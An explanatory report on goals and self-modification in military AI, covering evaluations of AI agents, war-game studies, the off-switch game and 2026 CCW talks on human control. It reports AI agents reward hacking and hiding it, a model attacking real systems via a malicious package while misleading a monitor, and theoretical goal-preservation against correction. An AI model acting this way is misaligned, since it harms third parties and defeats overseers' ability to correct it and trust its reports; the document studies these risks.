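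### The drone that "killed" its operator

Many people first encountered the idea of a capable weapon with a bad goal through a story told in May 2023. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. In his account, the operator refused permission for some strikes, and the drone killed the operator for preventing it from earning points. After its trainers penalised this, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

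After the story spread around the world, Hamilton said he had misspoken. He said the Air Force had never run such a simulation and the scenario was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He still considered the outcome plausible.

A thought experiment can show how a score that omits something could in principle reward a terrible act. Finding out whether any software has behaved this way, or how often it would, requires studying software that engineers have actually run. This thought experiment also assumes that the drone's software has an action for attacking its own operator and can predict that doing so would raise its score. Neither is likely for a planner with a short list of actions.

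### How AI agents treat the goals they are given

Most of that evidence comes from language-model agents doing office work, programming and security exercises. Researchers study how often an agent follows the literal wording of a task but defeats its purpose. They call this cheating, or "reward hacking" when the agent exploits how its work is scored.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports results for 20 models on 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the scenarios cover 11 simulated environments and that the company runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

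| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The exact ranking deserves some caution. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Faisal reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But a margin of that size could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

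These figures are evidence against a careless version of the argument, in which more capable systems behave worse. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the strongest models available, and they cheated very little. A buyer who knew only that a model ranked near the top in capability would have had some reason to expect it to cheat less.

Capability may not have caused the good behaviour. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the difference may lie in how those companies train their models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend with capability in its own tests. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, researchers gave models hacking exercises with an explicit scope and rules, then used another language model to search the records for violations. Every model sometimes tried to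 cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI concluded that training methods substantially shape this behaviour and that raw capability is not the only influence. This is roughly consistent with capability-goal separation, and it means that people can improve the behaviour.

Supervisors can't rely on asking the software whether it cheated. In the British tests, models didn't consistently disclose cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Many left no trace of it in their written reasoning, and some assessed whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

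#### Seven runs on the real internet

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic analysed four incidents, made up of seven runs, in which its Claude models caused real harm by breaking into other organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to find hidden text on a target machine and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

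Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It registered an account at PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that all of this was a simulation. When researchers replayed the run with added signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

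Claude Opus 4.7's attack looks more like a targeting error. The model recognised that the company was real, but mistook it for the intended target because it shared a name with the fictional company in the exercise and was reachable from the exercise network. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In effect, the model had a target profile with two features and attacked the wrong company because it matched both. The model went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

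Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the runs. It blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and a bias towards interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that capable software picks up strange final goals, but much better evidence for premise 2. A weaker model told to find the same text would have got stuck at the first obstacle. Mythos 5 worked round several, including a failed attempt to pay for a phone number, and each success took it further from anything its developers wanted.

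The newer models also did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably explain the improvement, though it could not find a single cause of the original problem. It is also cautious about the 30% figure, because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

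#### Agents in groups

Agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat more often when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

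The random assignment makes this good evidence that exposure caused the cheating. If an army lets planning agents read one another's work, testing each agent separately could badly understate the problem. Reviewers would also have to remove a bad plan from the shared record, because marking it "rejected" leaves it there for other agents to copy.

### Language models in simulated wars

War games are closer to the decisions at issue, because the model chooses what a country or an army should do next. For a 2024 paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary nations. All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended towards arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

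*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets in 90 simulated crises across three regions of the world. All three models broke the rule of distinction by targeting civilian objects, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%, and they accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini 2.5, the more capable of the two, ordered 0.90. This comparison again doesn't support the idea that capability makes behaviour worse, though a handful of models can't establish a trend in either direction.

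Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models reasoned with some sophistication about deception and what the other side believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give way, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

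Of these studies, Payne's games best illustrate that a model can be capable without having good goals. The models were clearly good at strategy, but their skill didn't make them as reluctant to use nuclear weapons as most people would want a leader to be. The deadline result matters too, because military missions usually have deadlines. A developer who tested a model only in the open-ended game would have approved it as a restrained adviser, then found it less restrained in a crisis with a deadline.

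The games can't show what the models would do with real weapons. No one dies in a war game, and a model may well respond as if the game were fiction or a contest to be won. Human players also take risks in games that they would avoid in office. The designers also choose the options, and including many violent ones will produce more violence. The models are older than those in Gray Swan's table, and a company that sold one for military planning would presumably train and instruct it differently. The results are a good reason to distrust an untested general-purpose model as a source of military goals, but they are weak evidence about how often a purpose-built one would fail.

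### From office software to weapons

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the inference in its title, that the trouble will be greater where the stakes are higher. The inference has some support. Faisal reports that, in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misbehaviour. AISI names military decision-making among the fields where unintended actions could have very serious consequences. The underlying fault, pursuing what someone measured instead of what they wanted, also appears in systems without a language model, such as the dogfighting agents that made head-on attacks.

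How well the evidence from office agents applies depends mostly on which software an army is considering. It is nearly irrelevant to the loitering munition, whose program can fly, search, match and strike but cannot register an account or delete a colleague's file. The program's likely failures are a bad target profile or a bad ranking rule, and data on office agents will not reveal either.

Planning software at a headquarters is a much better match. It may run on a model from the same families, read shared documents, write orders for other programs and work for hours on a loosely worded task. Gray Swan's cheating rates still can't be used to estimate how often such software would propose an improper target, because the test scenarios come from ordinary work. A different set of scenarios would give different rates and might change the order of the models.

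Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real systems while insisting that they were simulated. Anthropic also found that one of its monitoring programs would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. This is especially concerning in a military setting, because armed forces train and test in simulation, use the same software in war, and design their exercise screens to look like the real thing. An AI planner with the same bias could treat a real strike list as another exercise, and an automated supervisor that relied on the planner's account could make the same mistake.

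## What happens if a weapon changes its own objectives?

Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own parameters, learned behaviour, goals or code. If a munition's recognition program kept learning after launch, or planning software at headquarters rewrote its own instructions, the software in use could differ from the software that people tested. Updates that engineers install don't count as self-modification, but they raise some of the same problems because they also replace something a commander had approved.

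### Four kinds of self-modification

| Kind of change | Example with the loitering munition | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Changing mission parameters | It extends its own search from two hours to three | Ordinary programming is enough; armed forces rarely publish whether fielded weapons do it |
| Learning during use | It adjusts its recognition program in flight, using what its sensors record | Mainly research |
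| Replacing one goal with another | It stops looking for air-defence vehicles and attacks a command post | Goal-reasoning agents in simulators and a few sea trials |
| Rewriting code or training a successor | It writes new targeting software for the next munition | Research and some deployed AI agents, but no publicly known weapon |

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports that a growing number of deployed weapons systems already contain machine learning, including drones and uncrewed boats and submarines. But a trained network learns nothing more in use if engineers freeze it before installing it. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, discusses future weapons that would use reinforcement learning in the field. Such a weapon would try different actions and adjust itself according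 to the results, so training and use would become one process.

Learning during use can change a weapon's goal without changing its stored instruction. Suppose a munition is instructed to destroy air-defence vehicles, but its recognition program gradually starts to classify fuel lorries as air-defence vehicles. The munition would then attack fuel lorries, and anyone who inspected only the instruction would find nothing wrong.

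### What self-improving agents have shown

The best evidence on self-modification comes from agents built on language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, from changes to the "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse. Parameter changes are lasting and affect many tasks at once. A reviewer can also read a rewritten prompt but cannot read a retrained network in the same way.

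Ren and colleagues write that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. They review applications in software engineering, web browsing, games, science, robotics and computer control.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a programming agent that rewrites its own code. They ran it for 80 rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few successors.
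2. That agent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and keeps it if it runs and can still edit code.

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, coding agents gave themselves better editing tools and working methods, and the share of problems they solved on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model, the tests, and the rules for choosing which agents to build on stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues left training a new model to later work. The experiment therefore shows software improving its means to a goal that people had fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the system so that it can also modify its procedure for producing modifications, though each new agent must still be evaluated.

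*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) has more worrying implications for weapons. Every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated. One agent that had at first avoided clicking on phishing websites lost this caution completely, though nobody had set out to remove it. Similarly, a targeting network that retrained itself to find more vehicles might get worse at rejecting civilian ones, although experiments on language models can't show how likely that is.

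### An approval for a weapon that no longer exists

Commanders approve a weapon, and lawyers review it, based on how it behaved in tests. If a material change makes the weapon behave in ways nobody tested, the earlier approval and review no longer cover it. The changed version is unauthorised until someone tests and approves it, even if it performs well.

A hypothetical example shows how much a small change can matter. Suppose the munition's search area contains 5 air-defence vehicles and 500 civilian ones. In testing, the recognition program detected 95% of air-defence vehicles and mistook 0.1% of civilian vehicles for them. The program then adapts in the field, and its false-alarm rate rises to 1%. The table gives the average results if the munition examines every vehicle once.

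| | As tested | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence vehicles identified | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Civilian vehicles misidentified | 0.5 | 5 |
| Identifications that are correct | 4.75 ÷ 5.25, about 90% | 4.75 ÷ 9.75, about 49% |
| All vehicles classified correctly | 99.9% | 99.0% |

When the weapon the commander approved identified a vehicle as a target, it was right about nine times in ten. The adapted version is right slightly less than half the time. If it used its four charges on vehicles picked at random from those it had identified as targets, about two would hit civilian vehicles. A tester could easily miss this change by looking at overall accuracy, shown in the last row. Civilian vehicles outnumber targets by a hundred to one, so a tenfold rise in false alarms lowers overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

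The change could also come in steps too small to notice. If each adjustment raised the false-alarm rate by 10% of its current value, 25 adjustments would raise it more than tenfold.

Adaptation might instead improve the weapon. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about 99% of identifications would be correct, and an army that insisted on the older version would endanger more civilians. This is consistent with the authorisation argument, which is that the commander cannot know whether the new version is better or worse until someone tests it.

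Hua objects more broadly that a learning weapon may not need human control to comply with the law, and that such control may even hinder compliance. The weapon could weigh more information than a person, and do so faster. Hua supports Alan Schuller's test, which requires only that the weapon's compliance with IHL be reasonably predictable. Hua would also require designers to make compliance as predictable as they can, for instance by programming the weapon to minimise civilian harm.

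This is a serious argument against requiring a person to approve every attack. It is a weaker argument against requiring authorisation, because someone still has to establish that compliance remains predictable after the weapon has changed. "Minimise civilian harm" is an incomplete goal, because a weapon could achieve it by never firing. Engineers would have to specify how much risk to civilians is acceptable for each vehicle destroyed, which is the kind of goal a person with authority should set.

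### Legal review of a weapon that keeps learning

The main treaty rule on legal review is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct such reviews. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

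Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, point out that legal reviews rely on the assumption that an assessment made before a weapon enters service still holds while it is in use. This assumption is weaker when companies deliver military AI as a service and keep updating or retraining it. Goussac and Liivoja consider Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions a better legal basis for reviewing such systems. It obliges states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them, and that duty is not limited to new weapons or to the period before use. They still consider reviews insufficient on their own, partly because a national procedure can't settle what form of human involvement the law should require.

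Lawyers disagree about when a changed weapon becomes "new". Buchan argues that it does so only after a material change. A state needs a new review if engineers modify software that defends its own networks so that it pursues attackers into theirs, but not if they make a drone lighter to save fuel. Buchan therefore rejects the continuous review throughout a weapon's life that Australia and some scholars favour. The campaign group Article 36 took a stricter view in 2017, holding that any change in the configuration of sensors and computing needs further evaluation.

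US Army policy resembles Buchan's test. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, if soldiers alter a weapon already in service enough to substantially change its intended use or likely effects, the earlier legal opinion no longer counts and Army lawyers must review the weapon again. The adapted munition would need a new review by that standard because, although its intended use is the same, it misidentifies ten times as many civilian vehicles.

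Buchan's test is sensible for changes that people make, because an update has a date and someone who installed it. A weapon that learns during use may change without either. Lawyers may not need to review it continuously, but engineers would need to keep measuring its false-alarm rate to find out whether a material change has happened. Otherwise the first sign of one could be a mistaken strike on a lorry. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* warns that many problems with military AI will become apparent only after failures have harmed people.

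A review could also approve a learning process instead of one fixed behaviour. Lawyers would assess how the weapon behaves now and everything it could learn before the next review. This is feasible only if engineers restrict the learning tightly, because otherwise there are far too many possible behaviours for anyone to examine. They might, for example, let the software learn new reasons to reject a target but never discard existing ones. The weapon could then get better at recognising ambulances, but it would also miss some real targets.

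### When the danger is a goal that stays the same

The opposite worry is that a system would keep its goals and block people from correcting them. Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom gave reasons to expect this from a sufficiently capable system. Omohundro wrote of "basic drives", tendencies that advanced AI systems would show unless designers counteracted them. Bostrom calls the tendency to preserve goals "goal-content integrity". A system is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to it. This doesn't require a survival instinct or any attachment to the goal.

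A planning system might have the final goal of stopping all traffic through a valley. If the government then agreed to a ceasefire and wanted the road open for aid convoys, it would need to change that goal. A planner that judged the new goal by its old one would count the change as a failure, because lorries would get through. If it could postpone the update or hide part of its plan, the old goal would give it a reason to do so.

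Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, since an intelligent system would routinely change its subgoals as it learned more. He also allows that a system might change a final goal to become a more trustworthy partner in a bargain, because others care what its goals are, or because it has a goal about which goals to have. It might also drop part of its goals if storing or processing that part took too many resources relative to the chance that it would ever matter. This last exception could be dangerous in a weapon, which might delete a rule against attacking hospital trains because the rule almost never affects a decision.

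To protect its goal, a system needs some representation of that goal, the ability to predict what a change would do, and a way to prevent the change. The munition's recognition program has none of these. A learning algorithm adjusts it without checking the adjustment against the goal, so drift is the more realistic fault. A capable headquarters planning program with access to its own files and settings might have all three. Its users would have to guard against drift and also make sure that they could still correct the program.

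### Totschnig's case that a machine could revise its goals

*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) rejects the view that a rational machine would never change its final goal. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it operates without human guidance. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, which Kant described as the capacity to "give oneself the law". A weapon that carries out a fixed purpose without human guidance is autonomous only in the engineers' sense. Totschnig argues that a future machine with a general understanding of the world could be autonomous in Kant's sense too.

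The opposing view, which Totschnig calls the "finality argument", is that a rational agent judges every action by its final goal, so it would not abandon that goal because doing so would make achieving it less likely. Yet people sometimes abandon a political cause for their families, or their families for a political cause. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution left humans with disordered motives, so most people never had one final goal. Totschnig grants that this reply has some force, but he disputes the deeper assumption that a goal is separate from the agent's understanding of the world.

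Part of the attack concerns what a goal means. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine turns the whole universe into paper clips. Totschnig, following Steve Petersen, asks whether an object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. Precise technical terms don't remove the problem, because they depend on scientific theories that may be wrong. Someone who received an old order to collect "phlogiston", a substance chemists once believed in, would have to decide what the order's author would have wanted. A machine that keeps learning will keep reinterpreting its instructions, and nobody can foresee the result.

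Totschnig also argues that a machine with general intelligence would know that a goal is valid only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that its own values appeared to justify. Totschnig concludes that we have no reason to fear a machine that relentlessly makes paper clips, or to hope that a superhuman machine would stay under human control.

The point about meaning is the stronger of the two, and it applies to much simpler machines than Totschnig had in mind. The munition that comes to treat fuel lorries as air-defence vehicles keeps its stated goal but pursues a different one in practice. The point about validity is less convincing, because a machine could understand that a goal lacks justification and still pursue it, much as Dung's imagined machine could write excellent ethics papers without acting on them. Totschnig also concedes that existing systems keep their goals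 fixed while they operate, because their understanding is limited to a narrow domain and doesn't change. A system that learned during use would lose part of that safeguard, because its understanding could change.

### The off-switch game

A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so even this goal gives it a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone. In the game, the robot aims to maximise a person's utility, a numerical measure of how much that person values each outcome, but it is uncertain what the person values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

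Suppose an attack on a vehicle is worth +10 to a commander with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it is worth −20, perhaps because a bus is parked behind the vehicle. The software can't tell which case applies, but a well-informed operator can.

| Choice | Good attack (probability 0.9) | Bad attack (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Propose the attack and wait | +10 | 0, because the operator stops it | 9 |
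| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better by 2, the expected harm that the operator prevents (0.1 × 20). More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. An order to stop is then useful evidence about what the person wants, so the robot has no reason to prevent it.

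The advantage can disappear in several ways, all of them common in war:

- Delay: if waiting costs more than 2, perhaps because the vehicle is about to drive away, attacking at once has the higher expected value.
- Operator error: if the operator misjudges a fraction e of both good and bad attacks, waiting is worth 9 − 11e. This falls below 7 once e exceeds about 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.
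- Overconfidence: suppose the software learns to put the probability of a good attack at 0.99 when it is really still 0.9. By its own calculation, attacking is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so a delay that costs 0.3 is enough to make it attack. The operator's check is as valuable as before, but the software now has almost no reason to wait for it.

The overconfidence seen in the game could also arise through self-modification. A weapon that learned during use could become less likely to accept correction, even if its off switch and stated goal stayed the same.

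Jamming removes the option of waiting. The software must then choose between attacking, worth 7, and switching off, worth nothing. If it maximises expected value, it will attack, even though one in ten such attacks is bad. A commander who finds that risk unacceptable needs a rule that forbids the munition from attacking without a link, whatever the software calculates.

The game describes a machine designed to serve a person's preferences. Most weapons stop because they are programmed to follow a stop command, and for a simple munition an unconditional command is safer than any incentive. Incentives matter more for a planning system capable of finding a way around the command. Its designers would want it to remain uncertain about what its commander values, and to treat an order to stop as information about those values.

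### Adapting to decoys and jamming

Armed forces have a strong argument against forbidding adaptation, because the enemy adapts too. In their Lieber Institute article, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. They say the software may need an update within hours, not weeks or months, and point to how quickly Russia and Ukraine respond to each other's innovations. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* adds that training data rarely match the battlefield, where data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately misleading, so military AI must allow for regular updates.

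A weapon's performance can change even when its software is frozen. Suppose the enemy uses the same trick on its air-defence vehicles, and the munition's detection rate falls from 95% to 20%. The unchanged program now identifies 1 air-defence vehicle on average and still misidentifies 0.5 civilian vehicles, so only about 67% of its identifications are correct. The commander's approval is no longer justified, even though nobody has changed the code. But the frozen munition fails mainly by missing targets. A version that adapted in flight and restored 95% detection, but raised the false-alarm rate to 1%, would find 3.75 more air-defence vehicles and misidentify 4.5 more civilian ones.

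If a munition adapts in flight, the enemy can also choose the data it learns from. If the software learns that vehicles covered in tyres are targets, it may attack a lorry taking tyres to a garage. An enemy who understood this could make civilian vehicles look like targets, to waste the munition's charges or discredit the army that launched it.

Updating the program between missions avoids much of this danger. Engineers collect recordings from earlier flights, retrain the recognition program at a base, test it and install a new frozen version. A computer can quickly test the program on recorded images of about 3,000 varied civilian vehicles. If the program makes no mistakes, the testers can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. It is harder to obtain images that resemble the current battlefield, including lorries full of tyres.

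The renewed legal review could become the slowest step. McKee and Colclough think the US Army's centralised process cannot keep pace. They suggest letting lawyers in the field carry out preliminary reviews, letting regional commands approve some modifications to systems headquarters has already reviewed, and creating a fast-track board for urgent cases. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers on the battlefield will always have the technical knowledge or access to experts needed to review AI.

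Combining these ideas would probably work better than choosing one. Headquarters could review the munition once and set firm limits for later versions, such as a false-alarm rate below 0.1% on a specified set of images. A regional command could then approve an update that stayed within those limits and send anything else back for a full review. This would also establish when retraining on new enemy tactics calls for a new legal review, a question McKee and Colclough leave open.

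There is a stronger case for letting software adapt in flight if it only learns to fly through jamming, because that doesn't change what the munition may attack. But the munition has to determine its position to stay within the area limit, so it should break off if it can no longer determine whether it is inside the square. The target profile, ranking rule and mission parameters should stay fixed from launch unless an authorised person changes them. If the enemy finds a new disguise before the next update is ready, the army can send the old version over an area with fewer civilian vehicles, or keep the link open and have an operator approve each strike.

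## What do international talks and national rules require?

In 2026, governments came close to agreeing that only people should set or change a weapon's mission parameters. Such a rule would address the main danger of self-modification, which is that an army ends up using a weapon nobody approved. No treaty contains such a rule. The closest text is a clause that diplomats in Geneva rewrote several times between December 2025 and September 2026, and the evidence conflicts on whether they kept it.

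### A clause on mission parameters

The CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, negotiated over a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025 listed measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. One was to ensure that a weapon could not "significantly" change its own mission parameters unless a person intervened, and the draft expressly included changes from machine learning during use. Another was to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out on its own. A separate paragraph recommended reviewing any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

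The clause would have barred the loitering munition from extending its own search from two hours to three. It would probably also have barred it from learning in flight to count fuel lorries as air-defence vehicles, though the draft didn't specify whether the target profile is a mission parameter. It would have allowed the engineers' nearest-first rule, because that rule changes nothing after launch. The clause would have kept the weapon from changing what people had set, even where they had made a mistake.

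Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the word "significantly" in the text worried some participants at an online meeting in January for observers, including campaign groups and states outside the convention. They also pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after modifications. The worry about the word is reasonable, because changes that each look insignificant can add up to a large change in a recognition program.

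The 5 June version of the clause was more precise. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly Hankyoreh 21, reports that it barred substantial changes to the target or mission parameters of a weapon in operation unless a human carried out or authorised them. Adding target parameters settled the question about fuel lorries. "Carried out or authorised" is also firmer than "human intervention", which might mean little more than an operator acknowledging a message. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep the assurance that only a human can change these parameters.

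### Israel, China and the United States object

The group debated the clause on 1 September, during its last week of talks. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that afternoon, records objections from three countries with advanced armed forces.

Israel wanted to delete the condition about human authorisation and forbid only changes made "in a way that would violate IHL". It argued that software may lawfully update itself within limits that people have already set, without real-time human involvement. That is true of some useful functions, such as adjusting to a jammed navigation signal. But Israel's wording would also let a munition sent to find air-defence vehicles attack an enemy command post instead, as long as the attack was lawful, even though the commander had not ordered it.

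The existing wording may already have met much of Israel's concern, because it didn't say when a person had to authorise a change. A commander could authorise the munition before launch to search for an extra hour if it has found nothing. The difficulty is how broad such advance permission may be. A commander who authorised "any change that helps to open the valley" would comply with the wording but make the clause almost worthless.

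China said the clause might imply constant human control throughout an operation. It also found the neighbouring clause on scale, duration and area too restrictive, and wanted to keep only the reference to types of target. The American delegation said the clause on parameters posed practical and legal problems. It said it had raised concerns repeatedly since the previous session, but didn't explain them in that debate.

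The Americans did offer two alternatives for nearby clauses. One was to take feasible measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. The other, adapted from a CCW protocol on mines and similar devices, was to neutralise or deactivate a weapon, where feasible, when it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated". The second comes closer to control over goals than anything in the chair's draft, because it depends on whether the original purpose still holds. If headquarters cancels the dawn crossing, the munition no longer serves its purpose and the army should deactivate it. With the link switched off, though, the army could say that deactivation wasn't feasible. The proposal also would not stop the software from changing its own parameters.

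Among the clause's supporters, the United Arab Emirates said that it preserved human control over substantial changes. Belgium wanted it stricter because "a human" could be anyone, even an employee of the manufacturer who approves a change the weapon proposes. It suggested specifying a human operating the system. This would exclude the manufacturer's employee, but an operator who can approve single strikes doesn't necessarily have the authority to change a mission. A better test would be whether the person has authority over the parameter being changed.

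### Did the clause survive?

On Thursday 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft of the group's final report. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he explained that "material" now replaced terms such as "substantially", which he considered unhelpfully ambiguous. Britain had made a similar argument in the debate on reviewing modified weapons, saying that lawyers who review weapons were more familiar with a test of materiality, according to another United Nations transcript. The term is familiar to lawyers, but engineers can't tell from it how large an error rate has to get before a change is material.

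On Friday afternoon, hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said for the record that it interpreted paragraph 36D as not ruling out autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised, according to the United Nations transcript. However, Hankyoreh 21's comparison of the June draft with the final report, which appeared on 14 September, lists the clause on target and mission parameters among those that the negotiators removed.

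The paragraph numbers help to explain what Türkiye was discussing. The clause was 38C on Tuesday. On Thursday the chair deleted an earlier paragraph and split one item in the list of measures in two, which would make the clause 37D, where he said "material" now appeared. Removing one more earlier paragraph would make it 36D, and Hankyoreh 21 reports that one did disappear, a ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. So a version of the clause was almost certainly still in the draft on Friday afternoon.

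| Date | State of the clause |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | No significant change by the system without human intervention, including through real-time learning |
| 5 June 2026 | No substantial change to target or mission parameters unless a human makes or authorises it |
| 1 September | Israel, China and the United States object; Belgium wants it stricter |
| 3 September | "Material" replaces "substantially" |
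| 4 September, afternoon | Türkiye interprets 36D as allowing autonomy within authorised parameters |
| 4 September, adopted report | Removed, according to Hankyoreh 21 |

Türkiye's and Hankyoreh 21's accounts would both be right if delegations deleted the clause that evening. Türkiye was speaking about the paragraphs agreed "so far", and the group was due to meet again at 7.30 p.m. to finish the report. Both would also be right if a weaker version of the clause stayed in the report and the magazine treated the June version as deleted. Hankyoreh 21 is better evidence for the adopted text because it describes the published report, while Türkiye was describing a draft, but its account doesn't rule out a weaker version. The chair's summary a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, mentions measures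 for exercising control and human judgment but doesn't list them.

If a version did survive, Türkiye's interpretation would matter. Few people would object to a munition finding its own way around a storm, but self-protection is a harder case. If the commander had authorised self-protection in general terms, Türkiye's reading would apparently let the munition use a charge against any air-defence vehicle that threatened its route, as in the earlier case of the ridge.

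### The order of three words

Delegations spent even more of that Tuesday debating whether the text should say "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". In the first phrase, "human" naturally applies to both nouns, while in the second it may apply only to "judgment".

The chair proposed the second version as a compromise. Israel supported it because the original phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Britain said human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an army may need to comply with the law, and that keeping human judgment was what mattered. Australia also accepted the change. It said control and human judgment are a means of complying with IHL, and that there is no separate legal obligation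 to exercise them.

Pakistan replied that people are the ones who limit the area, set the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate a weapon. If the text used only the word "control", someone could read it as allowing a machine to control itself. Belgium added that "human judgment and control" was already a concession by states that had wanted "meaningful human control". China also favoured the original order, although it opposed the clause on parameters. A country's preference about the phrase is therefore weak evidence of which limits it will accept.

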